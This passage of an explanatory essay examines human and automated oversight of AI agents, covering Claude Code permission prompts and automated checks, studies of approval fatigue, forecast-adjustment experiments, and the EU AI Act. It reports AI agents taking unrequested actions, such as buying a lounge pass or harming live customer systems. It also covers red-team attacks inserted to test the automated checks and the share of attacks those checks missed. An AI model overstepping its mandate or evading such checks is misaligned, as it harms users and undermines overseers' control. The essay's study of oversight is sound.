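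The 89% also doesn't measure false alarms, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its product. The figures may still be right, but a company has more reason to publish a comparison that favours its plans.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as harming a live system customers use, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have differed in their experience or in the tasks they gave the agent.

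An independent experiment found that people caught many more unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

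The conditions were much easier than in Anthropic's experiment. The prompts described each action in plain language, people were meant to block more than a third of the actions, and each person saw fewer than 20 prompts. The results also measure something slightly different, because people can reasonably approve an action they didn't ask for. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Most of them probably thought it was a good idea.

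In another group, an AI model screened the actions first and referred to users all seven that went too far. Users still approved 46% of these actions, because the screening left the final decision to them. An automated check that blocks an action avoids this problem, but it may sometimes block an action the user wants.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the checks block three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

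Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. For these users, the automated check often covered actions that nobody had been reviewing.

### Sincere wishes and weak oversight

People can want oversight and still get little protection from it. Yan asked a third group to set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which suggests they wanted to decide for themselves. But when the agent asked about actions that went beyond the user's request, they approved 67% of them.

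This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who had to approve everything. Yet the two groups rated their sense of control similarly. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected, so they looked less carefully at each request. Some of the difference could also come from recruitment, since Yan later added participants only to this group.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% often approved some type of action without close review, so at least 27% did both. Doing both can be consistent, since a developer may want the prompt as a last chance to stop something bizarre without intending to study every command. But that works only if the developer looks at the prompt long enough to notice that something is bizarre.

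Researchers and companies can therefore misread approvals. They may conclude that people who approve everything never wanted oversight, when those people are tired or can't understand the requests. Or they may take a click as proof that someone checked the action. Planting harmless errors and counting how many of them people catch gives better evidence of whether oversight works, especially if people are doing their usual work. Most experiments instead use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

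Misreading approvals matters more when software learns from them. An agent might stop asking for permission to delete once the shop owner has approved 200 deletions in a row. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the agent stopped asking, an owner who had been too tired to review the requests could lose a safeguard they still want.

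## How the power to intervene affects reliance

People may rely on a system more if they can correct it. The shop owner might refuse to let the agent file a tax form unseen, but happily delegate the form if they can change any entry first. In experiments, people are much more willing to use a system if they can change its output even slightly. However, being able to change the output doesn't always help them catch errors.

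### Forecasts that people can adjust

Many people abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, in percentiles, from nine facts about each student. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model based on the same facts. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online. The table shows how many chose the model, depending on what they could do with its forecasts:

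| Power over the model's forecasts | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 32% | 47% |
| **Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts** | 73% | not tested |
| **Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles** | 76% | 71% |
| **Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles** | not tested | 71% |
| **Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles** | not tested | 68% |

Being able to adjust the forecasts made a large difference, but the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. The difference between 71% and 68% could be due to chance. On average, people also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who could adjust by 10 percentiles changed them by 5.0 on average, and those who could adjust by 2 changed them by 1.3.

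An adjustment of 2 percentiles could add little to anyone's earnings. In the second experiment, the bonus fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of error, so moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would add about 4 cents. The result fits the idea that some people value control for its own sake. But the instructions may also have contributed. Before choosing, participants had to type out their group's rule, and typing that they would "not be able to change" the estimates may have put some people off.

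These figures suggest that in the first experiment, about 32% of participants would use the model without any power to change it, and another 44% or so would use it only if they could adjust it. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, this second group doesn't trust the model, because their reliance depends on some control over it. Yet they did rely on it, and participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts on average, mainly because more of them used it.

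People also rely more on another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In an experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%.

### What happens after people use the model

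Participants in the first two experiments chose before they had any experience of the model. A third experiment, with 818 people, had two rounds of ten forecasts each. In the first round, some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could change them freely. They then learned how accurate their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round.

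People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were later more willing to use them unchanged. In the second round, 30% chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use the forecasts unchanged in the first round. Having control for a while may have made them more comfortable without it. But they had also made their own forecasts and learned how well they did, while the others had only watched the model. Some of the others may have overestimated how well their own forecasts would do.

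The third experiment also suggests that being able to change the model's forecasts mattered to people, apart from being able to see them. In the first experiment, people who couldn't change the forecasts didn't see them either, so both differences could have affected their choice. In the third, people who had to use the model unchanged did see each forecast, but they were still less satisfied with the method than people who could adjust the forecasts. They were also slightly less confident that the method worked well, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

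People's adjustments didn't necessarily improve the forecasts. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| **Own forecasts** | 24.5 |
| **Model, adjusted freely** | 20.3 |
| **Model, adjusted by up to 10** | 17.9 |
| **Model, unchanged** | 18.2 |

Freely adjusting the model's forecasts made them about two percentiles worse on average, but forecasts people made using their own judgement were about six percentiles worse than the model's. Allowing free adjustment would therefore reduce the average error if fewer than about two thirds of people would use a model they couldn't change, assuming that everyone would use a freely adjustable one and that these averages held for everyone. In the first two experiments, only 32% and 47% of people used the unchangeable model. This calculation is rough because people chose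 their own methods, so the errors partly reflect who chose each one.

Limited adjustment did even better, with about the same average error as the unchanged model. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend it to managers who want employees to use algorithms, but note that larger adjustments may help when people have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop owner who remembers that a restaurant bill was for a family birthday should be able to overrule the agent completely.

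Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also found again that tighter limits make little difference, this time by varying how many forecasts people could replace. They didn't test professional forecasters, and they acknowledge that people might reject a much less accurate algorithm even if they could adjust it. Their participants also knew the model's average error from the start, whereas people using a new AI agent usually don't.

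### Approving less and interrupting more

Some of the most detailed figures from outside the laboratory come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study of Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent at any moment.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The interruption rate was about 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions and about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

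Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In this account, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and users who approve less may still be watching. If so, they rely on the agent more while also intervening more, which would be hard to explain if intervening were simply a sign of distrust.

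But interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely. Someone who sees an unwanted command in a permission prompt can reject it, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. Suppose a user who reviews permission prompts interrupts the agent in 5% of turns and rejects a command in another 4%. After switching to automatic approval, the user interrupts in 9% of turns. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the user stops the agent no more often than before.

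The switch to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose users interrupted at one fixed rate in manual sessions and another in automatic ones, and experienced users differed only in having 40% automatic sessions instead of 20%. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in manual ones (assuming both kinds have the same number of turns). Such a large gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same kind of session.

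Users may step in more often over time because they give the agent harder tasks, an explanation Anthropic also mentions. Users interrupted more on complex tasks, and the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A shop owner who first has the agent rename files and later has it prepare the accounts will probably need to step in more often, even if they watch it no more closely.

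The users who stay may also differ from those who leave. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have been more inclined to automate their work from the start. Following the same people from their first session would show how much each changed.

Interruptions are an imperfect measure of monitoring too. About 32% of them were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The study also didn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt, so it can't show whether experienced users oversee the agent better.

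Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the figures for experienced users, which compare beginners with regular users rather than track a change over time. It shows that users can intervene less because the agent is working better, not because they are paying less attention.

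New users could now help test these explanations, because many start with automated checks instead of permission prompts. If they interrupt about as often as experienced users did in February, the missing prompts would probably explain the earlier increase. If they interrupt rarely at first and more often as they gain experience, that would favour Anthropic's explanation or the one about harder tasks.

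People may also rely on an agent more when software does the checking. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use the automated checks submit about 25% more sets of code changes. This is consistent with the idea that a safeguard makes people willing to delegate more, but the increase could also come from time saved by fewer interruptions. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use the checks, so the most productive ones may have been more likely to adopt them.

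### Explanations and forced thinking

Being able to correct a system is much more useful if people can tell when it is wrong. Designers often show an explanation with each suggestion to help people spot errors, but people may take it as a general sign of competence and not examine it. Another approach is to make people think about the suggestion before they accept it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these approaches with 199 online participants. For each question, participants looked at a picture of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time.

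Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think. They had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table combines these three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forced thinking |
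|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient** | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| **Would like to use the system often (1 to 5)** | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Forcing people to think helped them avoid the AI's mistakes, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without any AI. Warnings about the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone, so showing people when a system is unsure doesn't necessarily help them find its errors.

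Overall accuracy was about the same with forced thinking as with immediate explanations. The table's figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forced thinking, compared with 72% with immediate explanations. So forced thinking may have led them to reject some good suggestions as well as bad ones.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forced thinking raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, forced thinking would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. Even then, it could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The 5-point estimate is imprecise, so the threshold is only approximate.

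Forced thinking may also be unpopular, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it reduces errors. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forced-thinking designs more complex, but average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system didn't differ significantly between forced thinking and immediate explanations. They also found that people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

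The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking helped both people who enjoy mental effort and people who enjoy it less to find the right ingredient. But on the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute, the first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. A firm that tests a forced-thinking design only on employees who enjoy mental effort may overestimate how much it will help the rest.

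Some tools may be popular and also help people detect errors. For example, the highlighted path in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues made checking easier, unlike the 30-second wait. A similar tool for the shop owner would show each receipt next to its category and highlight the words the agent used to choose that category. That could make both good and bad answers easier to check.

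Other tools may make people feel in control without helping them exercise that control, as the permission rules in Yan's experiment seem to have done. Designers who measure only satisfaction could therefore choose a tool that makes oversight worse.

### When a safeguard only reassures

In the forecasting experiments, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. If people respond mainly to having some power, rather than to how much they can do with it, a nearly useless safeguard may increase reliance about as much as a good one. The experiments don't test this directly, since participants knew exactly how little they could change and weren't misled about the protection it gave them.

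More reliance isn't necessarily harmful, even with a weak safeguard. The forecasting model was more accurate than most participants, so persuading them to use it improved their results. Reliance is dangerous when a system needs good oversight to match the alternative, and people use it because they overestimate the oversight it has.

Suppose the shop owner's agent makes errors on 15% of sales tax forms, each leading to a $500 penalty. As before, filling in a form by hand costs $30 of the owner's time and checking the agent's work costs $3. If checks catch 80% of errors, using the agent costs

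$3 + 0.15 × 0.2 × $500 = $18

per form on average, which is better than doing it by hand. But suppose the checks catch only 14% of errors, about the same as the share of planted dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment. The cost is then

$3 + 0.15 × 0.86 × $500 = $67.50

or more than twice the cost of doing the work by hand. An owner who believes the first figure will delegate the forms, and would have been better off without the check if its absence had persuaded them to keep doing the work themselves.

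An experimenter could test whether people respond to real protection by offering them an agent with no stop button, a button that works in time, or a button that usually works too late. Participants would learn how reliable their button was before deciding how many tasks to delegate. If people with the late button delegated as much as people with the effective one, their reliance would depend on having a button, not on the protection it provides. Repeating the experiment without giving people this information would show whether they overestimate the button's reliability.

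### Laws that require human oversight

Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. These algorithms might help officials decide who receives a benefit or which defendants to release before trial. Green identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make it easier to justify faulty or controversial algorithms because a person is supposedly in charge.

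Because of the second flaw, oversight can do harm even if the reviewer never makes a decision worse. An agency might reject an unreliable algorithm that would decide alone, but with a reviewer in place, it can adopt the algorithm and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Elish makes a similar argument about people who take the blame for automated systems they can hardly control, but Green also considers why agencies adopt such systems.

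Reviewers may lack time as well as skill. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarizes Green's comments on reviewing Gmail account bans, where reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case has the formal power to reverse a ban but may not have time to find out whether the account owner did anything wrong.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act tries to make oversight more than a formality. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design of a high-risk AI system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

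- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt

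For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control or asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

The reference to automation bias addresses a real problem, but awareness alone may not reduce it much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. An on-screen warning might help an organization show that it had told its staff about the bias, but not make them better at finding errors.

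Having two people check an identification may also help less than it seems. If each person catches 60% of wrong identifications and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if both find the same faces hard to distinguish, or each assumes the other will look carefully, both will miss many more.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, citing delays in technical standards and national procedures that had made compliance more burdensome than expected. National Law Review reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113*, the date for a second category of high-risk systems,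 which includes AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, is 2 August 2028.

### Requiring evidence that oversight works

The power to intervene can still be useful even though oversight sometimes fails. A person may know something the system doesn't, or may be the only one who can stop it when it behaves in a way its designers didn't expect. The forced-thinking experiment also shows that people catch more errors with some designs than with others. A poor result may therefore be a reason to change the design, give reviewers more time or use a different safeguard, and not only to give up on oversight.

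Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public could review the justification before an agency adopted the algorithm. An agency could no longer assume that its reviewers will catch errors and find out only through a scandal that they don't.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". It doesn't say what share of errors reviewers must catch or how to measure that share, but technical standards could require a similar test. Without one, a provider could install a stop button, write clear instructions and warn users about automation bias, yet not know whether anyone would press the button in time.

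Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action of an AI agent, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It recommends giving users reliable information about what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in avoiding such a requirement, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports at least part of its argument. That evidence doesn't show that watching an agent and intervening when needed works better, since people may also fail to notice when they should intervene.

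Tests should include errors that the designers haven't seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated checks in Claude Code by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the checks, and Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the checks missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the figures don't show how often the checks fail in ordinary use.

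The same approach could work for human reviewers. Suppose a bank wants loan officers to review an AI system's recommendations. It could add 100 old applications with known correct outcomes to their usual work, including 20 with wrong recommendations. If the officers correct 12 of the 20 and wrongly overturn four of the other 80, their review raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 88. If they correct only three and wrongly overturn eight, it lowers the number to 75. The second result would be evidence that the review makes decisions worse (if all errors are equally costly), even though the officers have full power to overrule the system.
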